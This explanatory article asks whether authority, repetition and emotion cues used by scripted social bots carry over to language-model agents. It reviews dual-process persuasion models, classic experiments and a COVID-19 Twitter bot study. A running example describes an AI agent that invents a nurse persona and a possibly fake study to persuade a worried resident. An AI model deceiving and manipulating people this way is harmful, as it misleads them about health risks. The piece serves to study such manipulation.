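# Authority, repetition and emotion in AI-written influence campaigns: what carries over from social bots, and which defences still work

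## What social bots, language-model agents and mental shortcuts are

A social bot is a computer program that runs a social media account and interacts with people through it. Scientific American's *Biases Make People Vulnerable to Misinformation Spread by Social Media*, by Indiana University researchers, says that most social bots are harmless. Some hide what they are to boost false stories or to fake a grassroots movement, a practice called astroturfing. Older bots mostly passed on words that people had written. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce new text, let an account write its own posts and hold a conversation. The Scientific American article argues that the older bots exploited biases in how people judge information. Whether that explanation also fits accounts that write for themselves is an open question.

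### One claim, delivered twice

Suppose a social bot spreads the made-up claim that the new disinfectant in a town's tap water gives people migraines. It posts the claim forty times in a week in almost the same words, because its program either inserts a neighbourhood's name into a fixed sentence or reposts what a linked account has just posted. It doesn't reply when someone objects.

Another account picks out a post by a resident, Dana, who wonders why the water tastes odd, and replies only to her. The account claims to belong to a nurse with eleven years' experience whose daughter's headaches began the week the water supply changed, and it cites a study of the compound in a toxicology journal. When Dana mentions the council's safety report, the account suggests why the report might have missed the problem. The nurse and her daughter are invented, and the study may be too.

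The account with the forty posts is a scripted bot, meaning an automated social media account that reposts, copies or fills in templates but does not compose new text. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes the bots of the 2016 US presidential election similarly. They could repost, or reply with canned or echoed text, and they tended to stick to a single topic, so an account's history revealed that it was a bot. The account that wrote to Dana is a language-model agent, an account or program whose messages a large language model composes, often in reply to a particular person. The paper treats unrehearsed dialogue that adjusts to what the other person writes as the important novelty. But the distinction between the two types depends on whether a model composes the text, so an account that broadcasts model-written posts without answering anyone is still a language-model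 agent.

Neither term implies a purpose. An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. A seller of water filters who secretly runs both accounts is conducting an influence operation, and would still be conducting one if forty paid people typed the posts by hand. A bot that openly posts the weather forecast is not an influence operation.

The two deliveries also use different cues, which are features of a message or its source that invite readers to take a mental shortcut instead of thinking hard. The scripted bot uses repetition. The agent's message includes a worried mother, whose story may stir emotion, and two authority cues, the nurse's career and the journal. Authority cues are signs that a source is expert, official or experienced. Either machine can use the other's cues, since a template can begin "As a nurse" and an agent can repeat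 itself.

### When a cue matters

Psychologists usually explain the influence of such cues with dual-process theories, in which people reach a judgement either by careful, effortful thought or by a quicker process. Three of these theories come up often in writing about online manipulation. They overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains persuasion in terms of elaboration, the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue. Elaboration ranges from no thought to a full weighing of every argument. Near the upper end, persuasion follows the central route, in which the merits of the arguments change the person's attitude. Near the lower end, it follows the peripheral route, in which a simple cue changes the attitude without the person examining the arguments. The central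 route requires both motivation (for example, the topic matters to the reader) and ability (enough knowledge, an understandable message and no distraction). The model predicts that when either drops, cues gain influence relative to arguments.

Readers may rely on the nurse's word because they lack either the motivation or the knowledge to judge the arguments. A chemist three hundred miles away could assess the claim about the disinfectant but has no reason to bother. Dana has a reason, because she drinks the water, but she may be unable to assess the claim if she knows no chemistry. Petty and Cacioppo expect both readers to rely on cues. They also expect the resulting opinions to fade faster, be easier to argue away and be less likely to guide behaviour than opinions from the central route, unless something keeps reminding people of the cue.

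In this model, the same feature of a message can serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much and in what direction people think. The toxicology study is a cue if Dana only notices that it exists, but an argument if she considers what it measured. Repetition can also play more than one role. The model's diagram lists it among the things that affect a reader's ability to process a message, presumably because rereading gives another chance to take in the arguments, while elsewhere in the chapter repeated advertising keeps a cue in people's minds. Nobody can tell from the text of a message alone which role a feature will play.

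The heuristic-systematic model grew out of experiments by Chaiken (1980), who distinguished a systematic strategy, in which people work through the content of a message, from a heuristic one, in which they rely on simple decision rules. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) gives "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness" as examples of such rules. The model rests on two principles, that people spend as little effort as they can and that they stop when they feel as confident as the occasion requires. On this account, people think carefully when they are less confident than they want to be.

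In a made-up example, a reader scrolling past the nurse's reply starts with a confidence of 30 out of 100 and is content with 50. The nurse's credentials add 20, so the reader moves on with an opinion. Dana also starts at 30 but wants 90, because her children drink the water. The same credentials leave her 40 short, so she starts to read closely, provided she has the time and the knowledge. People therefore tend to rely on cues alone when they know little about the topic, are in a hurry, are distracted or see little at stake.

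So far the two models predict much the same thing, but they differ on what happens when somebody does think hard. In the heuristic-systematic model, both kinds of processing can run at once. Chaiken and Ledgerwood present the rival model as one in which the two routes exclude each other, though the 1986 wording is softer, with cues becoming "relatively less important" as scrutiny rises. They describe several possible results when both kinds of processing run together. If the cue and the arguments point the same way, their effects can add up. If they conflict, careful reading can cancel the cue. If the arguments are ambiguous, the cue can bias the careful reading itself. This last possibility is a worry for Dana because it could affect her even if she is careful by any ordinary standard. She might look up the study, find it hard to interpret, and read it as alarming because a nurse sent her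 to it.

The heuristic-systematic model also allows for motives other than getting the answer right. People who want to defend a view they already hold may pick the rule that suits them. A resident who distrusts the council can apply "experts know best" to the nurse and "outsiders can't be trusted" to the council's chemist. In this model, the strength of an authority cue depends largely on whether the authority supports the person's existing view.

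Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 and System 2 applies to judgement in general, not only to persuasion. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) uses System 1 for mental operations that are fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2 for those that are slow, effortful and deliberately controlled. System 2 also checks the impressions that System 1 produces, but the checking is usually lax. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the price that comes to mind for the ball is ten cents, though a moment's arithmetic gives five. Checking gets worse under time pressure, during a competing task and in a good mood. In *Of 2 Minds*, a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman warns that the two systems are useful fictions, shorthand for kinds of mental activity rather than two agents in the head.

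System 1 is a poor match for the peripheral route, because peripheral processing can be slow and deliberate. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to a student who has not revised for a multiple-choice test and reasons that "c" has already come up twice, so "b" is a better bet. The student is thinking deliberately, but not about the subject of the question. Similarly, Dana might reflect at some length that a nurse has nothing to gain by lying, and decide to believe her without ever weighing the claim about the water.

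Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) disputed the idea, shared by the elaboration likelihood and heuristic-systematic models, that persuasion works through two qualitatively different routes. They argued for a single route, on which a job title is simply evidence that takes little effort to use. The dispute has little effect on the practical prediction that easy-to-use evidence should count for more among people who are making little effort.

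### Authority, emotion, availability and repetition

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easy one. Kahneman defines it more strictly as attribute substitution, in which a person who has to judge one attribute instead judges a related one that comes to mind more readily, usually without noticing the switch.

A reader who relies on authority asks whether the source looks like somebody who would know, which is easier than judging whether the claim about the disinfectant is correct. Chaiken and Ledgerwood treat this as a learned association. Experts tend to be right, so people learn to infer correctness from expertise. Readers apply this rule only if it comes to mind at that moment and they consider it reliable in that case.

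People using the affect heuristic judge the risks, benefits or truth of something by how they feel about it. Kahneman, drawing on work by Paul Slovic and colleagues, mentions the safe concentration of a chemical as the kind of technical question that people answer this way. For example, dread at the thought of a sick child can determine how dangerous a disinfectant seems. Emotionally arousing material also attracts attention, which is a separate effect. An upsetting post may get more readers than a dull one without changing their estimate of the risk.

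Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, define the availability heuristic as estimating frequency or probability by how easily instances or associations come to mind. This is narrower than the term's everyday meaning. Asked how many people in town have had migraines since the switch, Dana immediately thinks of the nurse's daughter and two neighbours, and concludes that many people have. The heuristic is usually sensible because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency has made the recall easy.

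The illusory truth effect concerns a different judgement. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* defines it as the tendency to judge repeated statements as more true than new ones. In the usual experiment people first read a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and fresh ones. The size of the effect is then

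mean truth rating of repeated statements − mean truth rating of new statements.

The standard explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in (Hassan and Barber, 2021, *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*). Repetition makes a statement easier to process. Ease and truth often go together in ordinary life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth.

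Availability and illusory truth are easy to confuse because repetition can strengthen both. Tversky and Kahneman start from the old observation that repetition strengthens associations, and describe the availability heuristic as the reverse inference, in which people use the strength of an association to judge how frequent something is. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* lists ease of retrieval, along with ease of perceiving and imagining, among the kinds of ease that make a claim seem true. The two mechanisms are therefore related, but availability concerns how often people think something happens, while illusory truth concerns whether they think a claim is true.

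In the water story, forty copies of one sentence make it familiar but give Dana no cases to recall. If forty accounts each described a different sick relative, she would have many cases to recall, possibly without any account repeating another's sentence. A scripted bot can easily post the copies, and a language model can write the varied stories. If a researcher asks readers how common the migraines are, availability could distort their answers. To measure illusory truth, the researcher has to ask whether the statement is true.

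### Three meanings of transfer

To ask whether findings about scripted bots "transfer" to language-model agents is to ask three things at once.

Analysts can tell whether the cue appears in model-written messages by counting job titles, repeated claims or emotional words in the text, without involving readers.

Testing whether the cue changes readers' minds there requires a comparison in which some readers, chosen at random, get a message with the cue and others get the same message without it. Showing that the message persuades is not enough. Dana may have been persuaded by the agent's answer to the council's report and not by the nursing career. Engagement (likes, reposts, quotes and replies) is not enough evidence either, because people also repost things to mock them. The Breakout Scale uses six categories to measure how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts, but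 an operation can spread without changing anyone's opinion.

Some defences act on the reader. Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Other defences act on the accounts. Coordination detection, for example, looks for accounts under common control by their shared timing, links, infrastructure or behaviour.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A model may write "as a nurse" because the operator asked for it or because the phrase is common in its training text, and readers may ignore it. An experimenter can also add the title by hand and find that it shifts opinion, even if agents outside the laboratory seldom use such titles.

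Defences may also target features of a campaign other than the ones that persuade people. A filter for duplicate text would catch the forty posts and miss the replies to Dana, regardless of which had changed more minds. Coordination detection might catch both accounts because the filter seller ran them from one server, however good the nurse's story was. A warning about fake experts could teach Dana to distrust the nurse and still fail to protect her if the argument about the council's report had convinced her.

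## Psychology experiments on authority, repetition and emotion

Most of the evidence that cues can change minds comes from experiments on university students, many done decades before social media existed. Researchers gave people a message, varied one feature of it or its source, and compared the responses.

### A trusted name, and how long it lasts

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave a Yale history class booklets of four short articles on current controversies. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, and another was about whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription. Each article had two versions, which used much the same facts to support opposite conclusions, and each ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students saw the submarine article attributed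 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others saw the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

The students gave their opinions in that first survey, again straight after reading, and once more four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss measured net change, the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which they moved away. Straight after reading, it was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, based on the 61 students who attended all three sessions (122 cases for each kind of source). Students did about equally well on a quiz about the articles' facts for both kinds of source, so the source's name seems to have affected what they accepted and not what they learned.

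The gap varied widely by topic. On the submarine, net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted did slightly better than Fortune magazine. Each comparison had about thirty cases a side, too few to say much about any single topic.

Over the next four weeks the trusted sources lost 10.7 points and the distrusted sources gained 7.4, which left them at roughly 12% and 14%. The late gain for a distrusted source is called the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students remembered the content but stopped connecting it spontaneously with the source, and so lost their reason for rejecting it. Similarly, if Dana found out that the nurse was invented, she might dismiss the story that day but a month later remember the headaches without thinking of who had told her about them.

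The experiment had no neutral source, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made the message more persuasive or Pravda's name made it less persuasive. Hovland and Weiss lean towards the second explanation. In influence operations, the alternative to a fake nurse is usually an account with no stated profession, which readers have no particular reason to distrust. If most of the 16-point gap came from distrust of sources like Pravda, a fake credential would help less than the gap suggests.

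### When expertise should stop working

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested when a source's expertise matters. In the experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a tape arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The students believed they were helping to rate its broadcast quality.

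The experimenters varied three things. They told half the students that the university might bring in changes the following year, and the other half that changes would take effect in ten years, long after they had left. They attributed the report behind the tape either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The tape gave either eight strong arguments, such as that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, or eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

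The table gives the average attitude to the exam in each of the eight groups, on a standardised scale where higher means more favourable. A comparison group that heard no tape averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
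| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

To get the effect of expertise, take the average of the two expert groups in a row and subtract the average of the two non-expert groups. For students who might have to sit the exam, that gives

(0.64 − 0.38)/2 − (0.61 − 0.58)/2 ≈ 0.1.

For students who would never sit it, the same sum gives

(0.40 + 0.25)/2 − (−0.12 − 0.64)/2 ≈ 0.7.

Argument strength, by contrast, had a larger effect on students who might face the exam. Strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 among these students and by about 0.3 among those who wouldn't face it.

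So an authority cue should fail when the message affects readers personally and they can follow the arguments. Attributing weak arguments to the Commission did not make them persuasive to students who had something at stake. But those students were no harder to persuade in general. Strong arguments moved them about as much when attributed to a high-school class as when attributed to the Commission.

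The evidence for this pattern is weaker than its fame suggests. The interaction between relevance and expertise was only just statistically significant (p < .05), though the evidence for one between relevance and argument strength was stronger (p < .02). Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from the students who heard no tape, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam they might have to take. Uninvolved students liked the proposal better when it came from the Commission than when it came from a high-school class, but the experiment does not establish that the Commission's name changed their opinion from what it would otherwise have been. The Yale study has the same problem. However, the group that heard no tape had just 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real shift.

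As a check on the procedure, students rated the speaker's qualifications on an 11-point scale. Those who thought the source was an expert rated them at 6.8, against 5.7 for the non-expert source. Those who heard strong arguments rated them at 7.6, against 4.9 for weak arguments. Students therefore inferred expertise more strongly from the arguments than from the label, so an account that argues well may acquire some authority without claiming to be an expert.

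Other experiments found similar patterns with different cues. Chaiken varied a source's likability and the number of arguments it gave. Involved people changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of likability, while uninvolved people responded to likability and not to the number of arguments. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same split in 1983 with a magazine advertisement. Readers who expected to choose such a product soon responded to the quality of the claims, and the rest responded to the celebrity who endorsed it. In *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects*, the cue was which of two people in a conversation was easier to see. Involved observers judged the arguments regardless of who was more prominent, while less involved observers made more superficial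 judgements.

The pattern does not always appear. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that earlier tests of personal stakes "produced somewhat unstable results". It proposes that a personal stake makes people read even-handedly only if they have few existing ideas about the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. If Dana has settled views about the council, reading closely may mostly help her defend them.

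### Objections to the two routes

Kruglanski and Thompson's argument for a single route applies to the Missouri experiment. Students learned about the source from a short description, whereas the arguments filled a tape. Perhaps the uninvolved students relied on the source only because that information was short and easy to use. If so, a long, demanding account of a source's qualifications should sway involved readers more than uninvolved ones, and a very short argument should be able to sway people who are barely paying attention. Kruglanski and Thompson reported experiments with both results.

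The elaboration likelihood model already allows a source's expertise to serve as an argument as well as a cue, so a defender of two routes can fairly reply that involved readers who weigh a long list of qualifications are on the central route. But the model then needs a way to predict which role expertise will play in a given case.

Psychologists who agree that there are two kinds of processing have disagreed about where to draw the line between them. Chaiken treated the number of arguments as part of the content that careful readers think through. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a speaker has made many points without thinking about any of them, so the number could itself be a cue. They therefore kept the number at eight and varied the quality. But quality is hard to judge from a message's text. They chose their strong arguments by testing which ones led other students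 to think favourable thoughts, so "strong" means roughly "convincing to similar people who think about it".

The best way to test whether people read a message carefully is to give some of them strong arguments and others weak ones. If the two groups' attitudes differ a lot, people must have been weighing the arguments. This works well in an experiment, but it is of little use to an analyst who has found a single post by an influence operation, because there is no second version to compare it with.

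The two accounts make much the same predictions for short posts, but they differ on messages like the nurse's reply to Dana, where the credential is spread over an invented career, a sick daughter and perhaps several further messages. On the single-route account, an elaborate false biography could influence attentive readers who would not be persuaded by a bare job title.

### What comes to mind and what sounds familiar

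Tversky and Kahneman tested availability by playing people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group, asked to write down the names, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. People seem to have judged how many names there were by how easily they could recall them.

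In another of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because it is much easier to think of words by their first letter. Offering payment for accuracy in a version of this task made no difference.

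Nobody in these studies was trying to persuade anyone, so applying findings about lists of names to a health scare is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. If memorable cases count for more, one detailed account of a sick child could raise Dana's estimate of how many people are ill more than several vague complaints would. Tversky and Kahneman also cite experiments in which people judged an item more frequent when its repetitions were spread out than when they came close together. On that evidence, forty posts over a week should seem like more than forty posts in an hour.

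Repetition can also make a statement seem more likely to be true. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, were plausible but too obscure for most students to know. Students rated the statements that were repeated in every session as more likely to be true as the sessions went on, whether or not they were true. Their ratings of the statements that were not repeated stayed about the same.

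The sessions were two weeks apart, so the effect can't be only a short-lived result of having just read the statements. Because the statements were plausible and obscure, the finding may not apply to readers who know the answer or find the claim absurd. But prior commitment does not seem to protect people completely. In the later work, repeating climate-skeptical claims raised belief in them even among people who endorse climate science.

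Repetition may also make an opinion seem more popular than it is. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments on this. In the first, students read comments from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land, then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported it. The average estimate was 57% after one comment from one man, 66% after three comments from the same man, and 72% after one comment each from three men.

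The students may have taken the man's repetition as a sign that he knew others agreed. To rule this out, Weaver and colleagues showed people a single email from a member of an invented Belgian party, printed either once or three times as though the mail program had duplicated it. Estimates of support within the party were 38% with one copy and 44% with three. The difference remained when the analysis included only people who knew that they had read identical copies from one person. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles exposure to a scripted bot, and it suggests that readers can recognise the duplication and still be influenced by it.

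Knowing a group's views helped people discount repetition by one member, at least for a while. Harvard students who read one Republican repeatedly urging a more moderate position on abortion did not raise their estimates of Republican support for it. Princeton students knew that professional schools were unpopular on campus, and a fellow student's repeated calls for them did not raise estimates of support made immediately afterwards. But when students first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article, those who had read the repeated calls put student support at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for those who had read a single call. They seem to have kept the impression but forgotten its source, as in the sleeper effect.

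Weaver and colleagues report that one person repeating an opinion was, on average, 90% as influential as three people each expressing it once. This figure is easy to misread because it appears to compare the ratings themselves, and a single comment already produces a fairly high rating. In the New Jersey experiment, students put the focus group's support at 4.66 out of 7 after a single comment, 5.43 after three comments from one man, and 6.22 after one comment from each of three men. Counting only the increase over a single comment, one man repeating himself had about half the effect of three men (0.77 against 1.56). In an experiment about choosing a chief executive, however, one person repeating an opinion was at least as influential as three people. A range from about half to all of the three people's influence may therefore be a better summary than 90%.

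None of this shows that repetition by one person changes people's own opinions. Weaver and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which a student who gave three arguments for compulsory exams was no more persuasive than a student who gave one. They suspect that the listeners already knew most students opposed the exams and so discounted the repetition. People often take their lead from what they believe others think, so a false impression of popularity could still influence them. In the chief-executive experiment, students playing a consultant were more willing to recommend the option that one employee had kept repeating. But they were deciding on behalf of a group, so the group's wishes were a good reason to recommend it.

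### Feelings about risk

The experiments on emotion are less closely related to online persuasion than those on authority or repetition. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" to mean a quick sense that something is good or bad, which people may not notice. This is broader and milder than fear or anger.

People who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits. Actual risks and benefits, if anything, go together, since few people would tolerate something both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people derive both judgements from one overall feeling about the technology.

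If so, the link should get stronger when people have less time to think. In the first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, with either about five seconds for each rating or as long as they liked. For each item, the experimenters calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students. A correlation of −1 would mean that students who saw more risk always saw less benefit, in exact proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For water fluoridation, the item closest to Dana's disinfectant, it was −0.68 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. When the experimenters instead calculated the correlation for each student across items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline significant.

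In the second study, students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of a technology before and after reading a short passage about one or the other. A passage describing nuclear power as safe lowered its average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, though the passage contained no information about benefits. But the passages shifted the rating they were aimed at in only half of all cases. Where they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

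Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and a more rigorous statistical analysis. The result held up, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. The replication greatly strengthens the case that information about risk affects judgements of benefit. But as Efendic and colleagues point out, neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause this effect. People might instead reason that a well-regulated industry is probably useful too, or might base every answer on an overall judgement of the technology.

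For the water story, these studies predict that someone who comes to think the disinfectant is dangerous will also think its public health benefits are smaller, even if no post mentions those benefits. They don't show that emotional wording makes a false claim more believable. The second study used sober, factual summaries about accidents, fuel and electricity supply, and nobody had to judge whether a news story was true. Testing the effect of an influence operation's angry or frightening language would require keeping the claim the same and changing only the emotional wording.

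### Messages that could not answer back

In all these experiments, the message was fixed before anyone read or heard it. A Missouri student who found a flaw in a weak argument could reject it, and the tape could not offer a better one. A sender who sees the objection can drop the argument and try another. In the table, among students with a stake in the exam, replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised attitude scores by about 1.1, while replacing a high-school class with a national commission as the source raised them by about 0.1. Nobody in the experiment heard both sets of arguments, so these numbers don't show how far someone who had already formed an opinion would move. But they give some reason to expect that, with readers who care about the topic, being able to supply good arguments on demand would persuade more than a false credential.

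The experimenters also randomly assigned who had a personal stake and who heard from an expert. A sender who can read someone's earlier posts can instead match the approach to the person, relying on the nurse's career with a casual reader and on the toxicology with a worried parent. An experiment that assigns cues at random measures their average effect, which could be well below the effect of cues chosen for each reader.

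Careful thought gave the Missouri students some protection against poor arguments, but not against false ones. They could not check the statistics on the tape, whereas someone in Dana's position can at least try to look things up. The arguments counted as strong because other students had found them convincing. If the figures had been invented, the students who thought hardest would have been the most misled.

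Hovland and Weiss noted that their readers were a captive audience. Students in a classroom read every article to the end, unlike most people scrolling through a feed. A job title that has no effect on people who read the whole message could still affect how many people read it to the end, and none of these experiments was set up to measure that.

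## What field data show about scripted bots and these cues

Field data come from people scrolling through their own feeds, who were free to ignore what they saw, so the problem of the captive audience doesn't arise. But researchers don't control who sees what, and they can usually measure only what people clicked on, not what those people came to believe. Nearly all the data on bots and these cues come from Twitter (now X) between 2009 and 2021, before accounts with model-written posts were common. Researchers found the bots with programs that look for signs of automation. These programs make mistakes, but most of the automated accounts they caught in those years would have been scripted bots.

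### Counting cues in vaccine tweets

Ng, Zhou and Carley (2024), in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Triggers in COVID-19 Misinformation Tweets*, looked for cues in about 3.5 million English tweets they had classed as misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. The tweets came from the first week of each month between July 2020 and July 2021. A program called BotHunter scored each account from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be automated, based on features such as its name, posts and number of followers. Ng and colleagues counted accounts scoring 0.70 or more as bots and the rest as humans, which gave 1,768,838 bot tweets and 1,782,122 human tweets.

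They then wrote rules to automatically detect whether a tweet contained a "trigger" for any of eight biases. The table shows the four biases that correspond to authority, repetition and emotion. The last two columns give regression coefficients for retweets. A negative coefficient means that tweets with the trigger got fewer retweets.

| Trigger | Rule | Share of bot tweets | Share of human tweets | Retweets, bots | Retweets, humans |
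|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Mentions a listed public figure or a doctor's title, or the author is such a person | 0.06% (probably 6%) | 0.03% (probably 3%) | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| Availability | Account retweets or quotes the same tweet at least three times | 62.08% | 22.31% | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| Illusory truth | Account posts at least three tweets that are 80% similar | 7.06% | 3.15% | +0.02 | +0.01 |
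| Affect | At least three emotion words or one media item | 22.43% | 1.90% | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Every trigger was more common in bot tweets than in human ones. The largest gap was in reposting, which makes sense because reposting is easy to script.

The availability rule records that an account reposted something three times. It doesn't record whether any reader saw more than one copy, or found examples of vaccine injuries easier to recall afterwards, so it doesn't measure the availability heuristic as psychologists define it. The scripted bot in the water story would fall under this rule when it reposts a linked account and under the illusory truth rule when it fills in its template, though the two would look much alike to a reader. It is safer to treat both rules as measures of repetition.

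Ng and colleagues also had a rule for negativity, which needed only two negative words, and it gave exactly the same shares as the affect rule for both bots and humans. They concluded that the emotion in these tweets was entirely negative and merged the two labels. An exact match across 3.5 million tweets is surprising, because a tweet with two negative words and no other emotion should have met the negativity rule but not the affect rule.

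### Less engagement with authority and reposting

Ng and colleagues used regression to compare the engagement of tweets with and without each trigger, holding the other triggers constant. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of retweets, likes, quotes or replies, so a coefficient b translates into a percentage change of

100 × (e^b − 1).

Bot tweets with an authority trigger got about 25% fewer retweets than similar bot tweets without one (b = −0.29, and e^−0.29 ≈ 0.75). The figure was about 32% fewer for availability (b = −0.39) and about 5% more for affect (b = 0.05). Likes followed the same pattern, with about 22% fewer for authority, 27% fewer for availability and 4% more for affect.

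Authority and emotion were associated with less engagement when bots used them. Results for repetition were mixed, as near-copies were associated with 2% more retweets but 5% fewer likes. In human tweets, authority was associated with about 5% more retweets, and the other coefficients in the table were close to zero.

Ng and colleagues suggest that readers took repeated retweeting as a sign of automation. Their poster on the same research, *Social Bot Persuasion Techniques in COVID-19 Misinformation*, concludes that "increased repetition repels people". They also suggest that many people distrusted officials during the pandemic, and they think humans did better with authority than bots because humans knew which authorities their audience trusted.

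These explanations are plausible, but more ordinary ones fit the data just as well. The regression included only the triggers and did not adjust for an account's follower count or a tweet's topic or timing. The authority rule counts tweets by authorities as well as tweets about them, so some of the human tweets with this trigger may have come from doctors with large followings, who would get more retweets whatever they wrote.

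A more basic problem with the availability result is that every tweet with this trigger is, by definition, a retweet or a quote. When somebody likes or retweets a plain retweet, Twitter credits the original tweet. Reposts may therefore show little engagement of their own even if readers don't mind repetition. The results for near-copies, which presumably cover only what accounts posted themselves, are weaker and mixed, which suggests that the way Twitter counts engagement could explain a good part of the 32%.

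Ng and colleagues also report that engagement with bot tweets was highest when a tweet had two triggers and fell as the number rose further. They attribute the decline to cognitive overload. However, a tweet with many triggers is more likely to include availability, which has the most negative coefficient, so the pattern could appear without any overload.

### Problems with the labels and the figures

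Two trained annotators labelled 800 tweets to check the computer's labels, and a third settled their disagreements. On average, the computer's labels matched the human labels 43.5% of the time, while Ng and colleagues would expect random labels to match 14% of the time. Agreement was 83% for availability, 54% for affect and 2.1% for authority.

Ng and colleagues explain the last figure by noting that misinformation often cites vague authorities, such as "top medical professionals", which their list did not cover. A list of public figures and doctors' titles would probably also miss the nurse who wrote to Dana. The rule also catches tweets that make no appeal to authority, since a tweet attacking Anthony Fauci, the best-known US government scientist of the pandemic, gets the same label as one citing him. The coefficient of −0.29 therefore describes tweets that mention famous names or doctors,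 and is very weak evidence about bots that claim to be experts.

Ng later split the authority rule into explicit authorities, such as officials and public figures, and implicit ones, such as influencers. Each new rule matched the annotators about 62% of the time. That is a large improvement, but Ng derived the revised rules from the annotators' labels, and so seems to have used the same 800 tweets to write and test them. The engagement figures for authority did not change.

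The misinformation label is also doubtful. Ng and colleagues counted a tweet as misinformation if a language-processing program judged it similar enough to one of a few thousand tweets that people had sorted into categories such as conspiracy theories and fake cures. By this test, 98.6% of the bots' tweets were misinformation, against 65.5% of the humans'. Yet one of the examples they print calls for making "safe and effective" vaccines available to everyone on the planet.

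Other research makes the 98.6% look too high. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, the median daily automation score of accounts was 0.22 for tweets about vaccines in general and 0.25 for tweets linking to low-credibility news sites, a real but small difference. *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, a systematic review, cites a finding that 77% of the bots active in Twitter's vaccine debate were pro-vaccine. Ng and colleagues probably studied a mixture of false, true and merely opinionated tweets about vaccines.

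Several of the printed numbers conflict as well:

- The authority shares appear as 0.06% and 0.03%, but Ng and colleagues also state that 52,666 more bot tweets than human tweets had this trigger. Taking 6% of the bot tweets and subtracting 3% of the human ones gives almost exactly that number, so the printed shares are almost certainly a hundred times too small.
- For availability, the printed shares imply a gap of about 700,500 tweets, but the stated gap is 562,043. Misplacing a decimal point would not explain this.
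- One passage gives the fall in bot retweets for availability as 25%, which is the authority figure. The coefficient in the regression table gives 32%.
- The affect coefficient for human retweets is −4 × 10^−16. A number that small is typical of a computer's rounding error, and suggests that the affect variable was the same for every human tweet in that regression. If so, the study cannot show that emotion helps bots more than humans.

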